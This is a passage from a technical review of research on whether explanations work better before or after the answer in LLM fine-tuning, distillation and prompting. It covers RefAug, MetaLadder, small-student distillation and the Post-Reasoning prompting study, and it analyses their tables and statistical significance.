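Margins this small should be compared with the noise in training. In *MathFusion*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA3-8B three times on the original GSM8K and MATH solutions. The GSM8K scores were 63.1, 63.7 and 65.4, so two identical runs can differ by more than 2 points, and every GSM8K gap between front and back in the table is about that size or smaller. The MATH scores varied much less, at 17.4, 17.6 and 17.5, and MATH has nearly four times as many questions. The standard error of a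 difference on MATH is about 0.8 points for LLaMA3-8B and 1.0 for DeepSeekMath, so RefAug's front-placement gains of 1.4 and 2.4 points are roughly 1.7 and 2.5 standard errors. Front placement probably did help on MATH in this set-up, though the GSM8K results add little evidence.

But Zhang and colleagues' original experiment found the opposite on MATH, where back placement led by 29.40 to 27.34, a little over two standard errors. On GSM8K, front and back placement scored about the same (72.78 and 72.93). Chance could still explain one of the two MATH results, since each study trained only one model per placement.

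If both results are real, the source solutions may explain why they differ. Lin and colleagues used the original human-written solutions, which are short, while Zhang and colleagues ran their placement comparison on data that also included longer solutions from GPT-4-turbo. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on the original solutions writes about 186 tokens per answer, and one trained on GPT-4-turbo's writes about 424. A model that has learned to answer briefly might benefit more from extra reasoning before its answer. Nobody has tested this, and the two studies also differ in base models and training length.

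Front placement may also have been at a disadvantage in both studies, because the annotating model could see the correct solution when it wrote the RefAug sections. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that student models trained on such reasoning learn to state the answer early, even on new problems where they have no answer to work from. The habit persisted on the 387 test problems that all the compared models solved, with a gap of 9.4 percentage points. Text placed after a solution avoids this mismatch between training and testing, because by then the model has an answer. The mismatch should affect MetaLadder's analogies less than RefAug's alternative methods, since the analogous problem has a different answer.

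### Does RefAug help LLaMA3-8B at all?

The two studies also disagree about whether RefAug helps when used as its inventors intended, with back placement. It raised LLaMA3-8B's GSM8K score in the original paper but lowered it in the rerun. The table shows these results and two others for the same base model. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights.

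| Study | Epochs | Peak learning rate | Examples with RefAug | GSM8K, without and with RefAug | MATH, without and with RefAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 0.00001 | 15,000 | 64.6, 67.1 | 19.9, 22.1 |
| Lin and colleagues | 1 | 0.000005 | 15,000 | 61.5, 59.7 | 19.4, 20.3 |
| Lin and colleagues, plain solutions added | 1 | 0.000005 | 30,000 | 61.5, 64.9 | 19.4, 21.8 |
| Pei and colleagues | 3 | 0.000005 | 30,000 | 65.4, 67.3 | 17.5, 20.8 |
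| Pan and colleagues | 3 | 0.00001 | 30,000 | 65.5, 75.9 | 19.3, 32.6 |

The result in the last row looks so strong mainly because its training set also includes new GPT-4-turbo solutions. Zhang and colleagues got LLaMA3-8B to 71.7 on GSM8K by training on GPT-4-turbo's solutions alone, and to 75.7 after adding reflective sections.

The drop in the second row is 1.8 points, about one standard error, and scores rose on three of the six tests in that experiment and fell on the other three. DeepSeekMath's average rose from 47.3 to 49.2 with the same recipe. So the rerun is better read as finding no benefit for LLaMA3-8B than as finding harm. The original 2.5-point gain on GSM8K isn't decisive by itself either. Zhang and colleagues' stronger evidence is that scores improved on all seven of their tests, raising the average from 49.3 to 53.1.

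The most likely cause of the conflict is the amount of training. Both studies used 15,000 examples and processed 128 per update, but Lin and colleagues trained for one epoch (about 117 updates), while the original paper used three (about 351). Lin and colleagues also halved the peak learning rate. Their model trained without RefAug scored 3 points lower on GSM8K than the original paper's, as expected from a shorter run.

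A short run could hurt RefAug more than it hurts ordinary training. The reflective section makes up most of the training text, lengthening the average example from 171 tokens to 892. With three epochs the model may have time to learn both parts of each example, but with one epoch it may spend most of its few updates on text it will never write in the test.

Two other rows fit this account. When Lin and colleagues put plain solutions back in alongside the reflective examples, the GSM8K score rose to 64.9. Pei and colleagues kept the low learning rate but trained for three epochs, and RefAug raised the score by 3.2 points over the average of their three runs without it, which was 64.1. The 65.4 they report without RefAug is the best of those runs. The low learning rate alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. Neither row is conclusive, because both training sets have twice as many examples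 as the one that showed the drop. The direct test would be to train on the same 15,000 examples for one epoch and for three, but none of these papers reports it.

The annotating model is a less likely explanation. Lin and colleagues say GPT-4o-mini wrote MetaLadder's text but don't say which model wrote the RefAug sections they trained on. If it was GPT-4o-mini, the sections may have been worse than GPT-4-turbo's. But on single questions, Mistral had done about as well when trained on sections written by an open LLaMA model as on GPT-4-turbo's, so a change of annotator shouldn't eliminate the benefit. The source solutions can't explain this conflict, since the first two rows both use the original ones.

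The three reruns come from overlapping teams and all appeared in March 2025. Across them, LLaMA3-8B trained with RefAug scored 59.7, 67.3 and 75.9 on GSM8K. The 1.3-point gain from moving the text to the front looks unreliable compared with that spread. It may disappear when training lasts longer than one epoch, since the two placements tied on GSM8K in the original three-epoch experiment.

### Learning from an analogy without writing it

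To save time at testing, Lin and colleagues let models trained on the full MetaLadder sequence write only the note on the type of problem. They then inserted the original question themselves, so that the models skipped the analogy and went straight to the solution. This cut LLaMA3-8B's time on the GSM8K test from 173 seconds to 111. To the researchers' surprise, it also improved accuracy. LLaMA3-8B's average over the six tests rose from 39.4 to 41.0 and DeepSeekMath's from 52.1 to 53.9, with gains in 11 of the 12 individual comparisons.

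The researchers doubled the length limit to 4,096 tokens to test the simplest explanation, that long answers were hitting the limit before the model reached a result. The scores hardly changed.

The shortcut and another of their experiments, in which they left the analogy out of training, together separate two things that front placement normally combines. These scores are for LLaMA3-8B, and in all three cases the model has the note and the copied question before the solution.

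| Trained on analogies | Writes an analogy in the test | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.7 | 21.0 |
| Yes | Yes | 66.2 | 22.4 |
| Yes | No | 69.4 | 24.0 |

The first and last models work from the same kinds of text when they answer, so the last model's higher scores must come from what training on the analogy did to the weights. The gain is 4.7 points on GSM8K and 3.0 on MATH, or about 2.6 and 3.6 standard errors. The second and last rows are the same model, and writing out the analogy lowers its scores by 3.2 points on GSM8K and 1.6 on MATH.

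One of the paper's examples suggests how writing out a practice problem can do harm. The problem is to find the sum of the roots of 1/x + 5x² = 6x − 24. A model with ordinary training wrongly gets 3. The MetaLadder model correctly states a formula for the sum of the roots that uses the first two coefficients of the polynomial, then works through a practice problem, 1/x + 4x² = 5x − 15. It rearranges this as 4x³ − 5x² + 5x − 1 = 0, but the last two terms should be 15x + 1. It then makes the same two mistakes in the real problem, writing 6x − 1 instead of 24x + 1. Its final answer, 6/5, is correct only because the sum doesn't depend on those terms. The product of the roots does, so the same mistakes would have made that answer wrong.

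Lin and colleagues attribute the advantage of front placement partly to the text guiding the model's reasoning during the test, as worked examples in a prompt do. Their shortcut result suggests otherwise when the text is an analogy. The explanation could still hold when the text is a copy of the question, because copying leaves little room for mistakes.

Like the shortcut, the back version of MetaLadder trains on the analogy and doesn't write it in the test, but it scores 64.1 and 21.9, well below the shortcut's 69.4 and 24.0. The back version also lacks the note, but removing the note from the full method lowered its scores by only 1.3 and 0.2 points, so the missing note is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The model seems to learn more from an analogy that comes before the solution, even if it doesn't write one in the test. Perhaps only front placement gives it practice at carrying a method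 over from one problem to the next, but this is a guess, since each condition was run only once.

In the front-versus-back ablation, if a front-placement model always writes its extra text, its score combines the gain from training on that text with the loss from writing it. RefAug's text might also do better in front if the model could skip writing it, but Lin and colleagues tested skipping only with their own method.

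### What the rerun can't reach

All six tests in *MetaLadder* use standalone questions. None includes an earlier solution for the model to continue, correct or defend, so the rerun measures only single-question accuracy. It doesn't test follow-up questions or error correction, where Zhang and colleagues found gaps of 12 to 16 points. Both studies could be right if front placement is slightly better for single questions under some recipes and back placement is much better for reflective tasks.

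Running MetaLadder on the follow-up test could help explain why back-placed RefAug does well there. MetaLadder's front-placed text contains a solved problem, then another question and its solution, which is roughly the layout of a conversation with follow-up questions. If RefAug does well because it teaches a model to continue after a finished solution, MetaLadder should do well too, despite its front placement. If the added text has to refer back to the answer to the original question, MetaLadder should gain much less.

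No later study seems to have repeated the placement comparison with worked solutions. Pei and colleagues trained RefAug only in its back-placed form, and the more recent comparisons use answers without worked solutions. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) puts explanations before or after labels in language tasks. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) uses the same explanation in both orders for questions about images, but trains on the two orders together, so it doesn't compare a front-trained model with a back-trained one. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), training a model to explain before it predicted a disease made its predictions worse, and performance recovered when the same explanations came after the label. That is the reverse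 of what Lin and colleagues found, in a setting where the back-placement model writes no reasoning before it answers.

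## Explanations before or after a bare answer in distillation

Wadhwa and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations helped more in training when they came after the bare answer than when they came before it. Early prompting results had suggested that an explanation after the answer would not help.

### The effect of position

The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, saw each question with its correct answer and wrote an explanation averaging 36 tokens. The students learned from three sets of multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA has five options per question and covers everyday knowledge, OpenbookQA has four and covers elementary science, and QuaRel has two and covers comparisons of physical quantities. For example, one QuaRel question asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder is likely to pitch a baseball faster. The students have roughly 2 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by today's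 standards, so their absolute scores matter less than the differences between versions of the same student.

| Student | Explanation | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 63.11 | 60.20 | 59.05 |
| GPT-2 | Front | 67.20 | 69.71 | 66.27 |
| GPT-2 | Back | 70.92 | 70.26 | 71.04 |
| Phi-1.5 | None | 67.77 | 56.81 | 76.82 |
| Phi-1.5 | Front | 70.83 | 63.49 | 79.99 |
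| Phi-1.5 | Back | 72.56 | 72.49 | 81.36 |
| Gemma-2B | None | 68.53 | 58.15 | 73.39 |
| Gemma-2B | Front | 70.61 | 65.85 | 74.90 |
| Gemma-2B | Back | 72.64 | 68.93 | 78.16 |

Back placement scored highest in all nine comparisons, and training without explanations scored lowest. On average, front placement added 5.0 points over no explanation and back placement added 8.3. Most of the individual gaps between front and back could be chance. GPT-2's 3.7-point gap on CommonsenseQA, which has 1,140 test questions, is about 1.9 standard errors, and only Phi-1.5's 9-point gap on OpenbookQA reaches three. Back placement probably has a small real advantage over front, since all nine results favor it, though they aren't independent because they reuse the same three tests. The gain from back placement over no explanation is much less likely to be chance. For GPT-2 on CommonsenseQA, it is 7.8 points,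 or four standard errors.

Wadhwa and colleagues also probed GPT-2 to estimate the model's answer at each layer, using only questions that all three versions got right. By layer 32, the back-placement version gave the correct answer a probability above 0.6 on 80% of these questions. The front-placement version reached this level at about layer 39, and the version trained without explanations at layer 44. So training on text after the answer changed how the network arrives at the answer.

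### Scrambling and cutting the explanation

The researchers next shuffled the words inside each explanation and trained the students again. GPT-2's score on CommonsenseQA fell from 67.20 to 34.56 with front placement, but only from 70.92 to 69.56 with back placement. Across all nine combinations of student and test, shuffling lowered scores by an average of 37 points with front placement and 1.2 with back placement, so shuffled explanations after the answer kept about six sevenths of the benefit of readable ones.

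Two details temper this contrast. On QuaRel, students with shuffled text in front scored between 21% and 45%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Scores that low mean the students often gave no usable answer or were systematically wrong, so some of the collapse probably comes from broken output rather than bad reasoning. Second, the paper's example of a shuffled explanation is nearly the original sentence backwards, which keeps neighbouring words together. If the example is typical, the scrambling was milder than a random shuffle.

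The researchers also replaced a growing share of the explanation with mask tokens, which stand for missing words. Masking up to about 20% made little difference in either position. By 60%, students trained with the explanation before the answer did worse than those trained without explanations, and often filled their whole output with masks before reaching an answer. Placing the explanation after the answer still helped at 60%, but with more masking, scores fell to those of training on answers alone. Extra tokens after the answer therefore help only if enough of them are real words.

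Extra tokens give the model more steps of computation when they come before the answer. To measure the effect of this, Wadhwa and colleagues replaced the explanation before the answer with a run of identical placeholder tokens. GPT-2's scores rose with up to about 11 placeholders, then levelled off and eventually fell, and they never reached the scores from real explanations.

The last set of controls kept only a few words. To find the important ones, the researchers took a GPT-2 trained with explanations in front and measured how much each token of the explanation affected the answer. Their method, integrated gradients, fades the text in from a neutral starting point over p small steps and averages how strongly the answer responds:

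importance of token i ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/p) × Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the token's numerical representation, xᵢ′ is its neutral starting value, f is the model's output for the answer, and the sum runs over the p steps. They kept the 15 highest-scoring tokens of each explanation and put them after the answer. For the baseball question, these tokens include "strength", "throw" and "faster".

| Text after the answer (GPT-2) | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
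|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.11 | 60.20 | 59.05 |
| Full explanation | 70.92 | 70.26 | 71.04 |
| Shuffled explanation | 69.56 | 70.15 | 70.56 |
| 15 key tokens | 71.30 | 74.86 | 71.26 |
| 15 key tokens, shuffled | 71.24 | 74.99 | 71.47 |
| Words chosen by people | not tested | not tested | 67.06 |
| 15 words most similar to the answer | 63.81 | 60.02 | 59.90 |

The key tokens, in any order, did at least as well as the full explanation. Words that paid annotators picked out as necessary (up to 15 per explanation) gave about two thirds of the gain. These words covered only 59% of the key tokens, so the annotators may have left out words that people find too obvious to mention. The words in the last row did not help. They came from Word2Vec, an older method that treats words as similar if they appear in similar contexts.

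### Why scrambled words can still teach something

Back placement still trains the student to predict each word of a scrambled explanation. Scrambling removes most of the grammatical clues to the next word, but the student can still learn which words are likely to appear. After the baseball question and its answer, it lowers its loss by assigning more probability to "strength" and "throw" than to "friction". This requires it to link bodybuilders with strength and strength with throwing, and those links can help it answer other questions about who is stronger. With early stopping, the student never generates the scrambled words, so it doesn't matter that they make no sense.

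This account also explains why the Word2Vec words failed. A model can predict words similar to the answer from the answer alone, so training on them teaches it nothing about the question.

When the same scrambled text comes before the answer, the model has to write it during the test. A random order has no right continuation, so what the model writes soon differs from anything in training. The answer then gets worse too, because a model trained this way relies heavily on the text before the answer.

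A later experiment on a larger model gives a similar but less extreme result. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained Mistral-7B to rate how natural a conversation sounds, using ratings alone, ratings with explanations, or ratings with random words in place of the explanations. Averaged over seven test sets, the squared error was 0.0179 with ratings alone and 0.0124 with real explanations. Random dictionary words reduced it only to 0.0168, and words drawn at random from the pool of real explanations reduced it to 0.0154. When the words came only from explanations of conversations with the same rating, the error was 0.0150, about halfway between the results for ratings alone and real explanations.

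Shah and colleagues attribute the benefit of random words to regularisation, meaning that noise in the training text stops the model from fitting the ratings too closely. That may explain the small benefit from dictionary words. The further improvement with relevant vocabulary fits the idea that the model learns which words go with which ratings. They scrambled the text more severely than Wadhwa and colleagues did, using words from other explanations, and coherent text clearly worked better. But the comparison is loose because the paper doesn't explicitly state the order of rating and explanation.

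### Consequences for the RefAug experiment

A gain from placing the explanation after the answer does not by itself show that a model has learned to reflect. The small students gained almost as much from relevant words in no particular order as from a readable justification. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on scrambled reflective sections, so they can't rule out that much of RefAug's gain of 7 to 9 points on single questions came from the relevant words alone.

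A scrambled control might well turn out differently in mathematics. The words "bodybuilders", "strength" and "faster" convey most of an explanation in any order, but shuffling the words and symbols of "12 × 2/3 = 8" destroys the calculation. Multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge also need few steps, so a student loses little by answering immediately.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this second point in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, with and without an explanation before the answer. The explanations lowered accuracy on 11 tasks but raised it by more than 40 points on each of the four mathematics datasets. Explanations tended to help more on tasks where LLaMA-2 wrote longer ones and on tasks where it did badly when trained on answers alone. Zhu and colleagues did not test putting the explanation after the answer, but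 their results show that a student that skips the explanation could lose much more accuracy in mathematics than on other tasks.

Wadhwa and colleagues also tested no reflective tasks, which limits what their controls can explain. The front and back RefAug models trained on the same words, so both could learn which words go with which problems. This could explain their gain over a model trained without reflective text, but it can hardly explain the 12-point gap in error correction between the front and back models.

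### Protecting a student from its own mistakes

Chen and colleagues also found an advantage for back placement, which they call post-thinking (post-semantic-thinking in an earlier version of the paper). But they emphasise the damage that a small student's mistakes do when the explanation comes first. In one of their examples, the student's explanation is mostly about Palm Beach International Airport and misses the point of the question. Answering first avoids such digressions and, with early stopping, is at least 50 times faster.

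Their second argument is that an explanation placed after the answer acts as an "error amplifier". A student that has given a wrong answer will generate a strange explanation for it, which differs from the teacher's and so increases the loss. This should focus training on the hard questions. They did find that the loss on questions the model gets wrong diverges from the loss on those it gets right when the explanation comes after the answer, but the two stay close when it comes before.

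The mechanism can't be quite as they describe it, though. Under teacher forcing, the text before the explanation always contains the correct answer, so the student is never trained to justify a wrong one. The gap in losses could have simpler causes. A student that doesn't understand a question will assign low probability to both the correct answer and the reasons for it. When the explanation comes first, the student can often copy the answer from it, so the loss on the answer stays low even for questions the student can't solve.

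Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo as the teacher and trained GPT2-Large and T5-Large on 12 datasets, five of which are in the table. Date Understanding asks for dates, StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that need several facts, and MultiArith contains simple word problems. The adaptive rows give results for a method that chooses the order of explanation and answer for each question.

| Student | Explanation | CommonsenseQA | Date Understanding | StrategyQA | MultiArith | GSM8K |
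|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | None | 52.66 | 62.16 | 63.31 | 22.22 | 6.14 |
| GPT2-Large | Front | 34.97 | 36.03 | 63.61 | 20.55 | 6.97 |
| GPT2-Large | Back | 56.42 | 67.56 | 63.90 | 23.88 | 6.59 |
| GPT2-Large | Adaptive | 56.67 | 72.07 | 65.06 | 25.55 | 7.66 |
| T5-Large | None | 69.53 | 86.48 | 63.46 | 12.22 | 5.45 |
| T5-Large | Front | 49.63 | 82.88 | 58.22 | 6.10 | 6.07 |
| T5-Large | Back | 70.59 | 83.78 | 64.91 | 12.22 | 5.91 |
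| T5-Large | Adaptive | 70.67 | 87.38 | 65.35 | 16.11 | 6.26 |

Back placement beat front placement in 18 of the 24 combinations of student and dataset, lost in 4 and tied in 2. Compared with using no explanation, back placement raised GPT2-Large's average by 1.8 points but lowered T5-Large's by 0.2, while front placement lowered them by 3.6 and 5.5 points respectively. For T5-Large, then, back placement did better only because it avoided the harm done by front placement. This fits the argument about mistaken explanations better than the idea that explanations provide a richer training signal.

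It also conflicts with Wadhwa and colleagues' results. On CommonsenseQA, explanations placed before the answer raised their students' scores by 2 to 4 points but lowered the scores of Chen and colleagues' students by 18 to 20. The length of the explanations may be the reason, though neither paper tests this. Chen and colleagues asked the teacher to think step by step and allowed up to 300 tokens, several times the average length in Wadhwa and colleagues' study, and a longer explanation gives a weak student more chances to make a mistake.

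### Choosing the order for each question

Some questions require the student model to work through steps before answering. Chen and colleagues mention one about reading the Bible 15 times, for which the student must work out how many Wednesdays there are in a year and how long the reading takes. Their adaptive method allows the student to give its reasoning either before or after the answer, depending on the question.

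They first train one model to explain before answering and another to explain after. They then compute both models' losses on every training example, using held-out portions of the data so that memorisation doesn't distort the comparison. Each example goes into the front or back group according to which model has the lower loss. Finally, they train a new student on both groups together with a small added module. The module takes the question and its word count as input and produces learned vectors that steer the student towards explaining first or answering first.

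The adaptive student did at least as well as both fixed orders on every dataset, though its lead was often only a point or two. The score also depended on how the examples were sorted. The full method scored 65.06 on StrategyQA, while a simpler version scored 62.88, lower than a student trained without explanations. The simpler version had no added module and put an example in the front group if the back-placement model got it wrong.

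The loss measures difficulty only indirectly. By the chain rule, the two orders would have the same total loss if both models had learned the same distribution, so comparing the losses shows which order a model fits better, not which is more likely to produce the right answer. The student's resulting choices only partly match human intuition. It explains first when asked whether ontology requires a scalpel, but answers immediately when asked whether food can be cooked in the cosmic microwave background.

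### Answer-first training in vision models

*Post-Reasoning* cites two vision studies from 2025 as evidence that answer-first fine-tuning does worse than training without reasoning. One of them, *Think or Not Think* (Li, Zhong and colleagues), used reinforcement learning instead of distillation. The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depends on a correct answer and, in the versions with reasoning, on the right format. The researchers compared reasoning first, answering first and no reasoning in two sizes of Qwen2-VL, a model that reads images and text.

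| Test | 2B: reasoning first | 2B: answer first | 2B: no reasoning | 7B: reasoning first | 7B: answer first | 7B: no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (spatial perception) | 70.36 | 73.65 | 76.76 | 80.36 | 81.61 | 80.67 |
| PuzzleVQA | 52.50 | 64.70 | 70.85 | 66.60 | 80.45 | 80.65 |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 27.72 | 26.94 | 29.17 | 24.78 | 28.11 | 29.39 |
| MathVista | 44.90 | 48.50 | 48.80 | 64.60 | 62.00 | 59.10 |
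| MathVision | 16.45 | 14.80 | 13.49 | 21.71 | 21.71 | 18.09 |

The results are more mixed than the citation suggests. Answering first did worse than no reasoning in six of the ten comparisons, most clearly for the 2B model on CVBench and PuzzleVQA. It did better in the other four, including both mathematics tests with the 7B model. It usually fell between the other two methods.

These findings don't contradict Wadhwa and colleagues. In distillation, the model learns to predict a teacher's explanation, which contains information about the question. These experiments had no teacher, and only the format of what the model wrote after its answer affected the reward, so that text couldn't supply the links between question and answer that seem to have helped the small language models.

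Putting explanations after the answer also worked better when a vision model was trained on a teacher's explanations. *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 900 examples to answer questions about films. Explanations before the answer made performance worse, partly because the model became biased towards the last option, while explanations of one or two sentences after the answer improved it substantially.

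Fine-tuning can even change which order works better for the same model. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, a 7B Qwen model judged whether a sentence matched an image. Before fine-tuning, it scored 79.2 on contradictory sentences when it explained first and 52.1 when it answered first. After training on both orders, it no longer needed to explain first, scoring 87.4 that way and 88.4 when it answered first.

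### Mathematics

No distillation study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare the two orders on mathematics with bare answers. Chen and colleagues' GSM8K results come closest, but they are weak evidence. With the explanation first, GPT2-Large solved five more of the 1,319 questions and T5-Large solved two more, and neither student solved more than 7% under either order.

A new comparison would need better explanations than those in the 2024 studies, which, like the RefAug sections, were written by models that could see the answer. One of Wadhwa and colleagues' examples begins "The answer is B because", so a student trained to write that explanation first would still state the answer before giving any reasons. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* reports that showing the teacher the answer lowered scores on MATH-500, a set of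 competition problems, by 16.2 points. Telling the teacher to derive the result before stating it recovered about two thirds of the loss. Placing explanations after the answer may therefore have worked better in 2024 partly because the explanations were poorly suited to coming first.

Diffusion language models provide evidence that order matters a great deal in mathematics at test time. They can fill in the parts of a response in any order, so they may settle on an answer before writing the steps. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) tested one on 247 GSM8K questions and reports an accuracy of 72.9% when the model reasoned step by step but could fill in the response in any order. Limiting how far it could jump ahead raised this to 87.4%. When told to give only the answer, it scored 45.7% with or without the limit. A gain of 8 points, the average that back placement brought to Wadhwa and colleagues'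 student models, would close only about a fifth of the gap between answering immediately and reasoning in order.

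## Asking a model to justify its answer afterwards

Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, unlike the training in the distillation experiments. The early test of prompts with worked steps after the answer found no benefit, but more recent studies have found small improvements from asking models to explain their answers after giving them.

### The 2022 control

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples, usually eight, before each test question. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The standard version gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought version first works out that 2 cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The control puts those steps after the answer, so a model that copies the layout must answer before it writes any steps.

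The table shows some of the results for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. In the last-letters task, the model has to give the last letter of each word in a name ("Lady Gaga" gives "ya"). In the coin task, it has to work out whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone.

| Task | Answer only | Steps after the answer | Steps before the answer |
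|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| MAWPS (simple word problems) | 43.2 | 43.6 | 57.9 |
| Date Understanding | 21.5 | 20.9 | 26.8 |
| Sports Understanding | 59.5 | 63.0 | 85.8 |
| Last letters | 5.8 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| Coin flips | 49.0 | 50.2 | 99.6 |

Over the eight tasks with LaMDA figures for all three versions, steps before the answer raised the score by an average of 24 points, while steps after it lowered the score by about a quarter of a point. In another control, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps and scored 6.4 on GSM8K, so extra tokens alone didn't help either. If the steps do more than help the model recall what it knows or give it more tokens, the natural explanation is that it works out the answer from them, which it can only do when they come first.

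Wei and colleagues concluded only that the steps do more than activate knowledge. Their result doesn't show that nothing after the answer can help. LaMDA could solve very few GSM8K problems in any condition, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect. The control also changed the order of text in the examples without asking the model to explain itself. And the explanations in the examples come before the new question, even when they follow their own answers. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) points out that they can still affect a prediction the model makes before explaining.

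### Early signs of a benefit

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to rate news summaries for qualities such as coherence and compared its ratings with people's. When they told ChatGPT to give only a score, the correlation with human ratings averaged 0.35 over four qualities. It rose to 0.50 when ChatGPT had to rate first and then explain the rating, and to 0.52 when it had to write the analysis first.

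Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to explain its rating picks one that is easy to explain, and that ratings close to human ones are easier to explain. But their results show that some or all of the benefit came from removing a restriction on the answer. When they dropped the words "score only" and asked how good the summary was on a scale, ChatGPT still mostly replied with a bare number, yet the correlation with human ratings rose to 0.43. That was more than half of the improvement from asking it to rate and explain. On a second dataset, of replies in conversations, the two prompts did equally well (0.54, up from 0.44).

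*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) gives mixed support. Requiring GPT-4 to justify its classifications raised its accuracy by 7.9 and 5.0 points on two of five datasets, and Gemini 1.5 gained 6.4 and 3.2 points on the same two. The effect on the other three was marginal and sometimes negative. GPT-4 mostly did slightly better when it gave the label before the explanation.

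### Thirteen models and one added phrase

Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria ran a much larger test in *Post-Reasoning*. They compared the instruction "State the final answer immediately" with the same instruction plus "and justify your answer". Both prompts included the same three examples, and they switched off any built-in reasoning. They tested ten open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three commercial ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini).

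The nine benchmarks include three levels of the AMC, a school mathematics competition, and two editions of the harder Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). GPQA has graduate-level science questions, MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard has a mix of reasoning tasks. Asking for a justification improved results in 99 of the 117 combinations of model and benchmark, or 84.62%.

| Benchmark | Combinations improved | Average relative gain | Average gain in points |
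|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 8, 10 and 12 | 37 of 39 | 24.99% | 3.0 |
| HMMT, two editions | 22 of 26 | 23.11% | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | 8 of 13 | 1.13% | 0.2 |
| GPQA | 11 of 13 | 10.14% | 4.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 of 13 | 4.45% | 1.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 11 of 13 | 3.16% | 1.8 |

The paper's headline figure is an average relative gain of 15.57%, while the average absolute gain is 2.1 percentage points. Relative gains look large when scores start near zero. For example, Ministral-3-8B went from 2.16% to 4.57% on the February HMMT, which is a relative gain of 112% but about ten more correct answers in roughly 400.

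Llama-3.3-70B had one of the largest gains in points, from 19.78% to 28.73% on AMC 8. Judging by the percentages, the set appears to have 268 questions, so the gain would be 24 more correct answers, or about 2.4 standard errors. On GSM8K the same model rose from 34.27% to 35.78%, which is 20 more of the 1,319 questions and less than one standard error. Few of the results are convincing alone. The evidence for a real effect is that so many of them are in the same direction, although they aren't independent tests because the models answered the same questions.

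Sin and colleagues say the benefit grows with the depth of reasoning a task requires. The relative gains fit this claim better than the gains in points, since scores on HMMT, the hardest of the mathematics tests, rose by only one point. Without reasoning, most of the open models solved fewer than a third of the GSM8K problems, so they had plenty of room to improve. That fits poorly with Sin and colleagues' suggestion that direct answers to GSM8K are already strong.

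### Token limits, hidden reasoning and outliers

Open models could write up to 2,048 tokens with the direct prompt and 4,096 with the justification prompt. For the commercial models, the paper gives these same limits in one place and 8,192 tokens in another. The different limits could affect scores if responses were cut off before the answer, but that seems to have been rare. The median response reached its answer after 10.5 tokens with the direct prompt and 10.9 with the justification prompt, and the scoring program found an answer in at least 99.6% of responses for every open model and benchmark. If that figure covers both prompts, missing answers can explain a difference of at most 0.4 points, which is more than the average gain on GSM8K but far less than the gain on AMC.

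The medians also suggest that models didn't reason before answering. With Llama-3.3-70B, the justification prompt delayed the answer by less than a tenth of a second, enough time for about three tokens at that model's speed. But a median can miss a minority of long responses, and two results on GPQA make this a concern. Qwen3.5-9B gained 15.05 points and Qwen3.5-27B gained 12.81, each about four standard errors. On MMLU-Pro, which is also multiple-choice, the same models changed by +0.57 and −0.13. If the models worked through some GPQA questions before stating a letter, the scores would show this pattern and the medians would barely change. Leaving out both results lowers the average gain on GPQA from 4.3 points to 2.5, but the average over all benchmarks only from 2.1 to 1.9.

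In a separate experiment with built-in reasoning switched on, the prompt's wording clearly changed how much some models reasoned before answering. Told to state the answer immediately, Qwen3-8B left its reasoning block empty on 78% of the AMC 8 problems and scored 23.51%. When the prompt also asked for a justification, it scored 91.79%. Sin and colleagues acknowledge this problem for Qwen3-8B. With a low level of reasoning, asking for a justification improved the three commercial models' scores in all 27 combinations, by an average of 4.3 points, about twice their gain with reasoning off. Longer reasoning before the answer could explain that gain too, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of text written after the answer.

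### Justification, summary or confidence

The researchers tested whether the kind of request matters by asking three of the open models to write something else after the answer. One prompt asked for a short summary and another for a statement of confidence with a brief explanation. The first row below shows the average of the three models' direct scores from the main experiment.

| What follows the answer | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
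|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.71 | 41.61 | 20.77 |
| Summary | 32.59 | 43.54 | 20.24 |
| Confidence | 34.53 | 44.40 | 21.05 |
| Justification | 35.88 | 45.26 | 21.76 |

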